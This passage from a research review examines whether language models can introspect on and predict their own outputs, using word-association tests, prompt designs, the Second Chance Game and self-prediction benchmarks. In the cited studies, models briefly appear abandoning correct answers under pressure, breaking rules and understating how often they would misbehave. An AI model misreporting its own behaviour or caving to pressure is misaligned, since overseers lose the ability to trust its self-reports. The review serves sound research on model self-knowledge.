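More lists bring the estimate closer to the true ceiling. For the five words above, the true ceiling is 86%, and the average estimate would be 90% with two lists per cue and 87% with ten. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this method's average estimate is never below the true ceiling. The estimate converges quickly for words whose p is near 0 or 1 and slowly for words whose p is near 0.5, where a few extra lists can easily change which answer looks best.

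Models' lists of five associates vary a good deal from run to run. Over the 126 runs per cue in *From Associations to Activations*, models gave an average of 14 to 32 different words per cue, depending on the model, compared with the five they would have given if their lists never varied.

This variation lowers the best possible score, but it can't explain precision below 50%. If a model estimates p accurately for each word and answers yes only when p is above 0.5, more than half of its yes answers will be correct over many words. A model whose yes answers are mostly wrong must be estimating p inaccurately or answering yes even when its estimate is 0.5 or lower.

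Saying yes to an unlikely word can be the best choice, depending on how accuracy is measured. To maximise raw accuracy, a model should say yes to words that appear in more than 50% of the lists, but to maximise balanced accuracy, the threshold should be the base rate. If the base rate is 30%, saying yes to a word that appears in 40% of the lists lowers expected raw accuracy but raises expected balanced accuracy. Some of the false yeses could therefore come from a low threshold rather than poor self-knowledge. A different prompt, such as one that asks for a probability, could distinguish between these explanations.

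### Why do models claim too many words?

Models most likely answer from common knowledge of which words go with the cue. This is an inference from the design and the pattern of errors, and the study did not test it. All the options come from cards on which people wrote words closely connected with the cue. A model that only checked whether "honey", "grizzly" and "Pooh" have something to do with bears would say yes to all three. It would correctly accept nearly every listed word and wrongly accept many of the others, which is the pattern Ezra and colleagues found.

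Guessing from common knowledge would also be reasonable, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' most repeated answers overlap with popular human ones. But a list of five has room for only some of the words related to bears, and common knowledge isn't enough to predict which of them a particular model would choose.

The way people write Taboo cards may make the problem worse. A good forbidden word is one that would make someone think of the keyword. "Pooh" quickly suggests "bear", but "bear" may not often suggest "Pooh". A model's list depends on which words the keyword brings up, so a model that judges only how closely two words are connected could be wrong about whether it would have listed "Pooh".

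Another experiment by Ezra and colleagues also suggests that models rely on general ideas about AI when they describe themselves. The researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that errors in its training data might lead it to choose Berlin. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question about which "berry" is not botanically a berry, with the explanation that everyday usage dominated its training data. Both models answered their own questions correctly, although their explanations describe plausible weaknesses of language models in general.

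A competing explanation is acquiescence bias, survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%. Asking which words were in a list could encourage this bias in models, since the question implies that some of them were.

However, language models don't all prefer yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. It also describes an experiment by Braun with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in which models leaned towards no in English. A preference for yes may well explain some models' false claims about their associations, but it less plausibly explains a pattern found across models from several companies.

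The two explanations predict different answers for unrelated words. A model that relies on common knowledge should reject "volcano" as an associate of "beach", while a model that tends to say yes to any word should often accept it. The Taboo cards contain only related words, so they can't separate the explanations.

Control words help separate errors caused by relatedness from a general tendency to say yes. In a memory test, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave Gemma, Llama and Qwen models several themed word lists, each missing one word closely related to all the others, and then asked 168 questions about whether particular words had been in the lists. The smaller Gemma model rejected every absent control word but only 79.8% of the closely related missing words, so relatedness misled it. The smaller Qwen model rejected 67.2% of the control words and 68.3% of the related ones, so it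 said yes too often whether or not the word was related.

When the list was in the conversation, the larger models in that study correctly rejected between 98.9% and 100% of the related words that were missing from it. The over-claiming in the association test, where the model can't look up its list, is therefore less likely to come from a general inability to reject related words.

### What a comparison with human norms would show

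Human association norms could help to test the common-knowledge explanation. Researchers could check whether the human association strength of each option word predicts the model's reports better than the model's own lists do. The most informative options would be pairs of words that people give equally often but the model lists at different rates. Suppose "honey" and "Pooh" have the same human strength for "bear", but the model lists "honey" in nine runs out of ten and "Pooh" in none. If the model claims both words equally often in the report session, it is probably relying on common knowledge. If it claims "honey" much more often, its reports reflect information that is not in the norms.

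The same comparison can include all the words at once, in a regression:

log-odds of a yes = a + b × (human association strength) + c × (share of the model's lists that contain the word)

The number a measures how readily the model says yes in general. A positive b means the model is more likely to claim a word that people often give. The number c measures how much the model's own lists help predict its reports after accounting for human strength. If c is close to zero, we can learn little about the model from its reports beyond what is already in the norms.

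A positive c could have more than one explanation. The norms are an imperfect measure of common knowledge, since a word that one person in 100 gave may be hardly more typical than a word that nobody gave. A model's answers might reflect these small differences in typicality more accurately than the norms do, or they might reflect how language models in general differ from people. Researchers would also need many lists per cue, because a single list is a noisy measure of what a model tends to write, and this noise would make c look smaller than it is.

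Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a similar analysis on other kinds of behaviour. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule, then tested whether these predictions helped predict a model's behaviour beyond the average behaviour of the other models. When models had only a description of the situation, the remaining correlation was 0.04, which is not distinguishable from zero. It was 0.12 when they saw the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar caution that even this small correlation could reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

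As a control, they also asked the model what capable AI agents in general would do. When the model could see the exact questions, its predictions about agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with its real behaviour, and its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.24. A word association test could use the same control by asking which words most people, or most language models, would list. If the model gives the same answers to that question as to the one about itself, its reports are probably generic.

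These results support the common-knowledge explanation only by analogy. In one of them, models understated how often they would behave badly, which is the opposite of the error in the association test, where they overstated how many words they had listed. A bias towards flattering self-descriptions might explain the first error but not the second, because having listed a word like "honey" isn't flattering.

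Before judging the reports, it would also help to know how much there is for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and that of other models, and c is here the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The result is the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. It ranged from about 0.04 for which academic subjects models find hard to about 0.97 for some tests of how models follow rules while carrying out tasks.

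For associations, r could instead be the correlation between a model's lists and the human norms. If r were 0.6 and the highest r possible given the noise were 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model or to language models in general. If r were 0.85, only about 11% would be. Even a model with excellent self-knowledge would then have little opportunity to show it, so a low c in the regression would be much weaker evidence against self-knowledge.

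### Newer models

No one has published a repeat of the association test on models released in 2026. All 15 original models are now out of date, so the 63% doesn't establish the limit of what current systems can do. Newer models have taken related tests, but none involves choosing which associated words the model would have listed.

The closest task in form is one by Zeng and colleagues, in which a model estimates how often a feature will appear in its output, which amounts to asking for p directly. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 saw a programming problem and estimated a 92% chance that its solution would use at least one function from a list of built-in functions. Only one of its five solutions did. The model had reasoned that the function "max" was the most common choice for such a problem. This shows how a model can overestimate the chance that it will write something because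 programmers normally write it. However, Zeng and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate.

Across all their tasks, they found that current models had some skill at predicting their own behaviour but were far from perfect. As in the Self-Execution Benchmark, more capable models did not always do better. On one task, smaller and mid-range models had more skill than several of the strongest.

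Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict the exact word at a given position, up to the tenth, in their own answer to a prompt. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%, with 57% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 43% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Larger models again did not reliably score higher, as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters came first and Hermes 4 with 405 billion came last. A score of 57% here is more impressive than 63% in the association test, because a random guess among all possible words would almost never be right. However, some of the words may be easy to guess for anyone who knows how such answers usually begin.

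Blandfort and Pawar's study included three recent systems: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between these models' self-reports and their behaviour was 0.02 higher than for smaller models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

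## Which prompt designs keep the report separate from the generation?

A new session stops a model from looking up its earlier list, but the model can still write a fresh list or guess the words that most people would give. The wording of the prompt and a ban on written reasoning can both make these shortcuts harder to use. The experiments below tested related tasks, mostly quiz questions, so we can only infer how their results apply to word associations.

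### Six prompts for one cue

Suppose the request in the generation session is "List five single words you associate with 'beach'. Reply with the words only." A researcher could ask for the report in any of these ways:

| Design | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Same conversation | "Was 'towel' in the list you just gave? Answer yes or no." |
| New session | "In an earlier conversation, you listed five single words you associate with 'beach'. Was 'towel' in the list? Answer yes or no." |
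| Hypothetical question | "If you were asked to list five single words you associate with 'beach', would 'towel' be in the list? Answer yes or no." |
| Choice among options | "If you were asked to list five single words you associate with 'beach', which of these would be in the list: sand, towel, crab, holiday, volcano? Reply with those words only." |
| Free recall | "If you were asked to list five single words you associate with 'beach', which words would you list? Reply with the words only." |
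| Property of the answer | "If you were asked to list five single words you associate with 'beach', what would be the first letter of your first word? Reply with one letter." |

If the model lists its associations and then answers a question about them in the same conversation, it can read the list, so a correct answer shows only that it can find a word in a text. This prompt is still useful for checking that the model understands the question. Asking for the prediction before the list doesn't solve the problem, because the model can then write a list that matches its prediction.

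A new session prevents this, as long as the model has no memory feature or tool that could recover the answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a tool, which lets a model query a copy of itself and see the copy's decision. This is a good way to find out what the model would do, but it lets the model answer without self-knowledge. The new-session prompt also has the drawback of asking about an event the model has no record of, so the model could reasonably reply that it doesn't know.

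The hypothetical question has the same best answer and doesn't assume that the model remembers anything. Results with such questions are mixed. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Laine and colleagues found that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, could predict their own outputs somewhat well. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) cites a negative result by Chen and colleagues. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* describes an "overwhelming failure" of models to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances.

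The hypothetical question also contains the whole original request, so a model may process it much as it would the request itself. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", which its training never included. The researchers restricted its output to the 50 possible labels, so it could have succeeded by ignoring the new question and answering the original one.

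Asking the model to choose among options makes it harder for the model to generate new associations instead of reporting, since a new list is no longer a valid reply. But it also makes knowledge of which associations are common among people more useful for answering, which was probably a problem in the Self-Execution Benchmark. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering words that people give equally often. It is also better to ask about one word per session, because words shown together may affect how the model judges each one.

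Free recall gives the model no hints, but it is almost the same task as the generation. Suppose a model's lists for "beach" always contain "sand", contain "waves" and "sun" 90% of the time each, "ocean" and "towel" 60%, "shells" and "surf" 40%, and "crab" 20%. If the model ignores the words "if you were asked" and simply writes another list, the number of words it shares with the original list will average

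Σ p(w | cue)² = 1 + 2(0.9²) + 2(0.6²) + 2(0.4²) + 0.2² = 3.7.

If the model knows its own probabilities and reports the five most likely words, its average score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.0. This knowledge therefore adds only 0.3 words to the score, and would add nothing if the lists never varied.

If a question asks for the first letter of the word the model would produce, the model can't answer by simply giving the word, such as "sand". It has to choose a word without writing it and then work out the letter. Binder and colleagues used questions of this type. "Beach" is a poor cue for them because "sand", "sun", "sea" and "surf" all start with S, so the model can make a good guess from common knowledge. A wrong answer could also come from poor spelling, which researchers can check by asking for the first letter of a word they supply.

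Naphade and colleagues ask the model for the word at a given position in the answer it would give "normally (at temperature 0)". Because the prompt specifies temperature 0, there is close to one right answer. In a list of associations, the third word would be harder to predict than the first, since it also depends on the two words before it.

### Why written reasoning matters

A model that is allowed to reason in writing can get around nearly all of these precautions. If the prompt asks for the first letter of the first word it would produce, the model can write "sand, waves, sun, ocean, towel" and then answer "S". The report session now contains a second generation, and the score measures how well that list agrees with the original one.

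Suppose the model writes a new list and says yes if the test word is in it. If the word appears in a share p of its lists, the answer is correct with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For "towel", which appears in 60% of lists, this is 52%, compared with 60% for the best possible answer. For a word that appears in 98% of lists, it is 96%, so a very repetitive model could score almost perfectly this way without being able to predict any of its words.

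Reasoning can greatly change how a model scores on a test of self-knowledge. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a game about who knows what. The relevant part tests whether a model notices that its information may be out of date, which is quite different from predicting words.

The model plays a character in a room where others put objects into containers. In one scenario, another player puts an apple in the box, then the model's character leaves while the other players stay. The model will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have moved the apple, so the model should give up half a point to ask its teammate. If its character had stayed, it should pass, which loses no points. Always asking or always passing scores 50%.

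Without written reasoning, no model scored notably above 50%, and newer or more capable models did no better than others. With reasoning, several recent models reached human level. In the apple scenario, GPT-5 chose to pass when it could not reason. When allowed to reason, it wrote that the players still in the room might have moved the apple, and then asked its teammate. The human comparison is rough because it relies on ten people recruited through online groups about AI alignment.

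In one of two control experiments that help explain the failures, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and gave it to seven of the more capable models, still without reasoning. Their average score rose from 53% to 92%. Six of them got everything right, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell to 43%. Most of these models could therefore choose the right move once the prompt stated what their character knew. Reasoning models often write a similar list themselves before they act.

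In the other control, Ackerman kept the story but asked six models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held. The models were right 61.5% of the time about themselves and 95% of the time about their teammate, so the rules of the game can't be the only cause of the failures.

The same model can appear to lack self-knowledge or to match people, depending on whether it can write out its reasoning before answering. In a word association test, only the score without reasoning shows whether a model can predict its words without producing them. Even then, a low score could mean that the model can't extract the information in a single step. Both versions are worth running and reporting separately.

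Telling a model not to reason may not be enough, since it can ignore the instruction. Ackerman switched the reasoning mode off and required the reply to contain only the chosen action. The first token of the reply determines that choice, so the model cannot write a draft first.

A researcher can also allow reasoning in the generation session and forbid it in the report. Naphade and colleagues did this with ethical dilemmas. Models reasoned about each dilemma and gave a probability for each of two actions. In other sessions, without reasoning, they either predicted those probabilities or answered the dilemma itself. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just reporting its immediate answers.

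However, the prediction prompt may only have led GPT-5.2 to give less extreme probabilities. The experiment's measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, so more cautious answers could score better without any self-knowledge. A word association test needs the same comparison with an immediate answer, to check whether a model's report matches its later lists better than a quick fresh list does.

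### The Second Chance Game

Researchers can also test whether a model can anticipate its answers without asking it to describe them. Ackerman does this because models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about inner life, so they can produce convincing self-descriptions that are not based on their own states. In a related test of confidence, superficial signs of a question's difficulty affected the models' stated confidence more than they affected the models' decisions in a game.

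In the Second Chance Game, a model first answers multiple-choice questions with four options. Ackerman used 447 science questions that require reasoning and 500 factual ones. In a new session, the model sees a question again with its earlier answer hidden. The prompt reads "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer", whether or not the answer was incorrect. To follow this instruction deliberately, the model has to work out which answer it gave.

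Some answers would change anyway, because any difference in the prompt can affect what a model writes. The control prompt is therefore nearly identical, but reads "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change with the control prompt, the size of the effect is

normalised lift = (g − n) / (1 − n).

A lift of 0 means the instruction had no effect, and a lift of 1 means the model always changed its answer in the game. For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers with the control prompt and 60% in the game would have a lift of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

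Many models changed their answers more often in the game, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But at best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Picking one of the four options at random would change the answer 75% of the time, well above every model's rate. A higher change rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what it would have said.

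Ackerman tested three other explanations, including that models pick at random and that they choose an implausible option to be safe. If they were picking at random, they would do no better than chance on the questions they had previously got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. If they were choosing an implausible option, they would avoid their original second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, shows that GPT-4o moved to its second choice in 44% of its changes on the science questions and 73% on the factual ones, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

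The third explanation, that models answer more randomly when told they were wrong, was harder to rule out. Several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, did answer more randomly in the game. Of the ten models analyzed, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often on both sets of questions in a way that none of the three explanations could account for.

Models were also more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about. This fits poorly with the idea that they recall or simulate their answer and then avoid it, because that method should work best for answers they were sure to give.

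Stating an answer is also a different ability from avoiding it. In another of Ackerman's games, Grok 3 could pass a question to a teammate, and it sometimes gave the answer it would have chosen without being asked. On short factual questions, that answer often matched the one it gave when asked directly. Yet in the Second Chance Game, Grok 3 failed to change its answers more often on the same set of questions. A hypothetical question would have made Grok 3 look better at self-prediction than the game did.

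Success in the game doesn't establish privileged access either. Quiz questions have correct answers, so a model can treat the option that looks most plausible as its earlier choice and pick another, as an outsider could. Word associations would be a better test if all the options were equally popular with people, because popularity would then give no clue to the model's earlier choice. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so current models may do better.

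### Can a model describe the spread of its answers?

A yes-or-no report can't show that "towel" appears in 60% of a model's lists. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could describe the range of answers they would give to factual questions and how likely each answer was.

For each question, the researchers collected 50 answers from a model and had the same model write a single description of its possible answers. They then gave a second model, the judge, another answer with one word missing. The judge estimated the probabilities of the missing word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the answers, the two estimates should agree. The SelfReflect score is the average distance between the two estimates, so a lower score is better.

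The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the models. The first column of scores is a baseline in which the model gives its most likely answer.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Description | Description after reasoning | Description after seeing 20 of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
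| QwQ 32B (a reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |

When models had to describe their answers unaided, only three fairly small models beat the baseline, by at most two points. The baseline is hard to beat because models often have only one answer to describe. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, gave the same answer every time to half of the questions. Reasoning made most of the larger models' descriptions worse.

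The descriptions often included answers that the model would hardly ever give. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 72B's descriptions contained several different answers almost regardless of whether its actual answers varied, though their figures show a weak connection. The descriptions gave several answers for about 67% of the questions where the actual answers agreed and about 85% of those where they differed.

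Fine-tuning a Qwen model on 10,000 good descriptions improved its performance on the questions it had trained on but not on new ones, which suggests that it memorised individual descriptions.

Models did much better after seeing 20 of their own answers. Of the 20 models, 19 then beat the baseline, and the smallest Qwen model matched it. In a comparison using Qwen2.5 72B's answers, the model's descriptions scored about as well as those written by people who had seen the answers. Most models can therefore describe a spread of answers, but they don't have reliable access to their own spread until they are shown it. Descriptions written after seeing the answers aren't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone could summarise the same answers.

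Models might make the same error with word associations. Qwen2.5-32B, which answered "beach" with "sand" first in all 100 runs, might report that it could also start with "waves" or "sun" because these are plausible associates. But answering a question about one word at a time is simpler than giving a full description, and the SelfReflect results don't show that models would fail at it.

### A design for word associations

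No one has yet run a word association test that takes all of these precautions. It could work as follows:

1. Choose cues that people answer in many different ways. Fix the request, the temperature and the reasoning setting, and run the request 200 times per cue, each time in a new session. Use 100 lists to choose the test words and the other 100 to score the reports. Otherwise, words that appeared unusually often by luck would seem more typical of the model than they are.

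2. Find pairs of words that people give about equally often but the model lists at very different rates. Add some unrelated control words, such as "volcano".

3. Ask for the report in a new session with no memory, tools or written reasoning, and with one test word per session. The prompt should repeat the original request exactly: "Suppose you were asked: 'List five single words you associate with "beach". Reply with the words only.' In how many of 100 separate conversations would your list contain 'towel'? Reply with a number only."

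4. In other sessions, ask how many of the lists would *not* contain the word. A model that tends to give high numbers will do so for both questions, and its two answers will add up to more than 100.

5. To check whether the model is relying on common knowledge, ask the same questions about the lists that most people would write and the lists that a typical language model would write.

6. Repeat the report with 20 of the model's lists in the prompt. If the model still gives poor estimates, it has trouble with the question or with percentages, and its earlier errors say little about self-knowledge.

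7. Run the report again with reasoning allowed, and check whether the model writes out a list before it answers. Keep these scores separate from the others.

8. Add a version of the Second Chance Game. Ask the model which of four words it associates most strongly with the cue, using words that people give equally often. In a new session, shuffle the words and write "Your earlier choice is not available. Choose a different word." For the control, write "Your earlier choice was lost. Choose again." The normalised lift then shows whether the model can avoid its own choice when neither the popularity of the words nor their order gives that choice away.

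## Does a model predict its own words better than another model can?

After extra training, some models predict their own short answers better than other models trained on the same examples do. This advantage mostly disappears on broader questions about behaviour. Even a clear advantage may only mean that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Nearly all of this research used tasks related to word association rather than word association itself. The closest was the game Codenames, in which players guess words from one-word clues. Language models did about as well with other models' clues as with their own.

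### The comparison with an outsider

The usual test of privileged access is to train model B on examples of model A's behaviour, then check whether A still predicts its own behaviour better than B does. For word associations, B might be trained on A's lists for thousands of cues and then asked to predict how often A lists "towel" for "beach".

Model B must not have access to model A's weights, the numbers that determine A's output, because anyone who has them can run A and read the answer.

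One model may also be a better predictor than the other, whichever model is the target. Researchers can correct for this by having each model predict both. If S(A→B) is A's score at predicting B, then

own-model advantage = ½ [S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B)].

Suppose every score is the sum of the predictor's general ability, the ease of predicting the target and, when a model predicts itself, a bonus. The formula adds A's general ability once and subtracts it once, so it cancels out. B's ability and the ease of predicting each model cancel out in the same way, leaving only the bonus.

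### Fine-tuned models and short answers

Binder and colleagues introduced the version of this test that later studies follow. They credit Kadavath and colleagues with an earlier comparison of the same kind, on whether models know which questions they can answer. Its results were mixed but generally positive.

The 2024 experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers first fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 examples. Each example paired a question about a property of the model's own hypothetical answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter, with the correct reply. The researchers got the correct replies by running the model on the original prompts at temperature 0.

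They then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Because fine-tuning had slightly changed the first model, they trained the second on the first model's new answers, which it would later have to predict. They tested both models on six sets of tasks left out of the training. For instance, a model trained on the second letter of Wikipedia completions might have to give the second letter of the next animal in a sequence.

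| Predictor | Accuracy at predicting Llama | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself more accurately than another model did. The advantage averaged about 15 percentage points across two comparisons (48.5% against 31.8%, and 49.4% against 36.6%). GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain this, because GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples in a separate analysis. For GPT-3.5, though, the advantage over other models was only 0.8 percentage points.

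Two further results make it less likely that the models had simply memorised facts about themselves. First, they became better at predicting how often they would give each answer, although training had shown them only their most likely answers. When a model had to predict the second letter of the next animal it would name, training on its own behaviour reduced the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is perfect. Training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The improvement held across several properties for GPT-4o but was smaller for Llama.

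For the second result, the researchers took GPT-4o after it had learned to predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to prompts such as "What is the next country: India, Thailand, Brazil". This also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although its training included no examples of predictions about its new behaviour.

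The advantage didn't extend to every task. One test asked whether a model would abandon its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. Llama had learned something about its own tendency to give in, but no more than GPT-4o had. The fine-tuned models also couldn't beat the most-common-answer baseline when predicting how long their responses would be, just as they couldn't with film reviews and stories.

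Binder and colleagues' easier tasks are similar to word association. Naming the next animal takes one word and has no correct answer, much like giving the first associate of "beach". This similarity is the best reason to expect that a model could predict its own associations better than an outsider could. But the models needed thousands of examples to learn to predict their own answers. Before training, they scored about the same as the baseline, so an ordinary chatbot might show no advantage on associations. Even after training, GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline at predicting the third word of its output, so it may also have trouble predicting the third associate in a list.

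### Similarity can look like self-knowledge

An accurate self-prediction can come from tendencies that a model shares with similar models. For example, model A might include "towel" in 60% of its lists for "beach", a very similar model B in 58%, and an unrelated model C in 20%. If A predicts a rate of 55% for itself, the prediction is 5 points from A's own rate, 35 points from C's, and 3 points from B's. Comparing A only with C would suggest that A has self-knowledge, even though its prediction describes B better than A.

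In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to separate self-knowledge from similarity between models. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, because they wanted to know whether models have self-knowledge without special training.

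Open models let researchers read off the probability of each word directly, so there is no need to collect hundreds of answers. For a text C with two possible next words, w₁ and w₂, the model's own preference is

ΔDirect = log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C).

This is positive if the model is more likely to write w₁. The researchers then asked the model which word was the better continuation, 1 or 2, and measured how probable each digit was as its reply. They asked once with w₁ as option 1 (prompt p₁) and once with w₂ as option 1 (prompt p₂), and averaged the results:

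ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))].

In an invented example, a model continues "We went to the beach and packed a" with "towel" 6% of the time and "crab" 0.3% of the time. Its ΔDirect is the natural logarithm of 6/0.3, or about 3.0. When asked which word is better, it picks "towel" 80% of the time if "towel" is option 1 and 60% of the time if it is option 2. Its ΔMeta is ½(log 4 + log 1.5), or about 0.9. Both numbers are positive, so the model's stated preference agrees with its actual one. A model that always favoured the digit 1 by the same amount would get a ΔMeta of zero, because averaging the two orders cancels that bias.

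Song and colleagues calculated how well each model's ΔMeta matched the ΔDirect of every model, including its own. This kept the predictor the same and changed the target, the reverse of Binder and colleagues' comparison. Song and colleagues also measured the similarity of each pair of models as the correlation between their ΔDirect scores. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than expected from this similarity alone.

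In the first experiment, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. The experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, and the main analysis covered the 294 pairs on which models disagreed most often. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. All the correlations were low, and even those between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

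The second experiment tested how models choose the next word, which is closer to word association. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two sets have no correct answers, so they leave more room for a model's own preferences. Again, Song and colleagues found no advantage for models predicting their own choices, beyond what similarity between models would explain, in any of the four sets.

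One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers asked about language rather than about the model. A model can reasonably answer "Which word is a better continuation?" from its knowledge of English, and if it does, it hasn't failed to report its own preference. The equivalent for word associations would be asking whether "sand" or "towel" goes better with "beach", rather than which one the model would list.

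Comparing near-twin models also makes the test very demanding. If two models would write almost the same words, a perfect self-report by one fits the other almost as well, so self-knowledge could show only on the items where they differ. Song and colleagues note that larger, closed models or other settings might give a positive result.

They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o are quite different, so each could have had trouble learning to imitate the other even if neither had special insight into itself.

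*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a way to reconcile the findings. On this view, models predict themselves better because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, and other models have learned different ones. This is a form of privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to be aware of its own processing. (The paper's experiments look for such awareness by concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's activation pattern to a running model.) For word associations, this privileged access would be much the same as the self-simulation described earlier.

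### Predicting the k-th word

Naphade and colleagues found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves even without fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes the task described earlier of predicting the k-th word of one's own answer, on which models scored 38% to 60%. They also had the models predict one another. Across all the benchmark's tasks, models were generally better at predicting themselves (p = 0.021). A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage.

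The p-value combines the word task with three others, so it doesn't establish an advantage for words in particular. The size of any such advantage is also unclear. In the results table, a row with the ambiguous label "Self Introspection" scores 54.6% on the word task, while the ten named models average 52.3%. If that row is the average for models predicting themselves and the other rows include predictions about other models, the advantage on words is only about two points.

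It also matters which words the models had to predict. The main text gives k a range of 1 to 10, but according to the appendix, the researchers tested only 1, 2 and 3. Early words are often easier to predict. If a story opens with "Once upon a time", anyone who guesses the opening gets the first three words right, but the tenth word depends on many more choices. The prompt also used "The" as its example of a correctly formatted reply, so a model could predict the first word correctly by copying the example when its answer began with "The".

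In this experiment, the models predicting another model's words had not been trained on that model's behaviour, so they were not as well informed as the model itself. A model that knew nothing about the target could guess the words it would write itself, and it would do worse when the target's answers differed from its own. Models would then predict themselves better than they predicted others, even if each knew only roughly how it would answer.

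The result suggests that models may predict some of their own word associations without special training, but it doesn't show that they could do so better than an outsider who had studied their lists. A repeat of the test with word associations should report each list position separately, since later associates are harder to predict.

### Guessing words from one's own clues

Two word games test self-knowledge less directly. A model that knows which associations it makes with a word should be able to write clues that work especially well for another copy of itself.

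The first game, Heads-Up, is part of Introspect-Bench. A model gets a secret word and writes ten clues for it. A new session of the same model then guesses the word from the clues. Scores ranged from 91.0% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 99.2% for GPT-4o.

Scores this high are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because almost anyone could guess a word from ten decent clues. If the clues for "beach" include sand, waves, shore and sunbathing, a person or a different model would guess it too. The main text says that models had to avoid synonyms and antonyms, but the prompt in the appendix forbids only the secret word itself, which would make the game easier. Comparing a model's score on its own clues with its score on other models' clues is more informative. If a model already guesses 95% of words from other models' clues, its own clues can add at most five percentage points. Using one clue per word would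 leave more room for a difference.

The second game is Codenames. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) had four language models play it in every combination of clue-giver and guesser. The board has 25 words, and only the clue-giver knows which nine belong to the team. Each turn, the clue-giver offers one word and a number, and the guesser picks the words it most associates with the clue. The score is the number of turns needed to find all nine words, so lower is better. Picking the one forbidden word loses the game and gives a score of 25.

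The researchers also tested three older programs that represent each word as a list of numbers and treat words with similar numbers as related. They played 100 games per combination. Averaging the results gives:

| Players | Same model in both roles | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 10.5 turns | 10.9 turns |
| Three word-vector programs | 5.9 turns | 9.6 turns |

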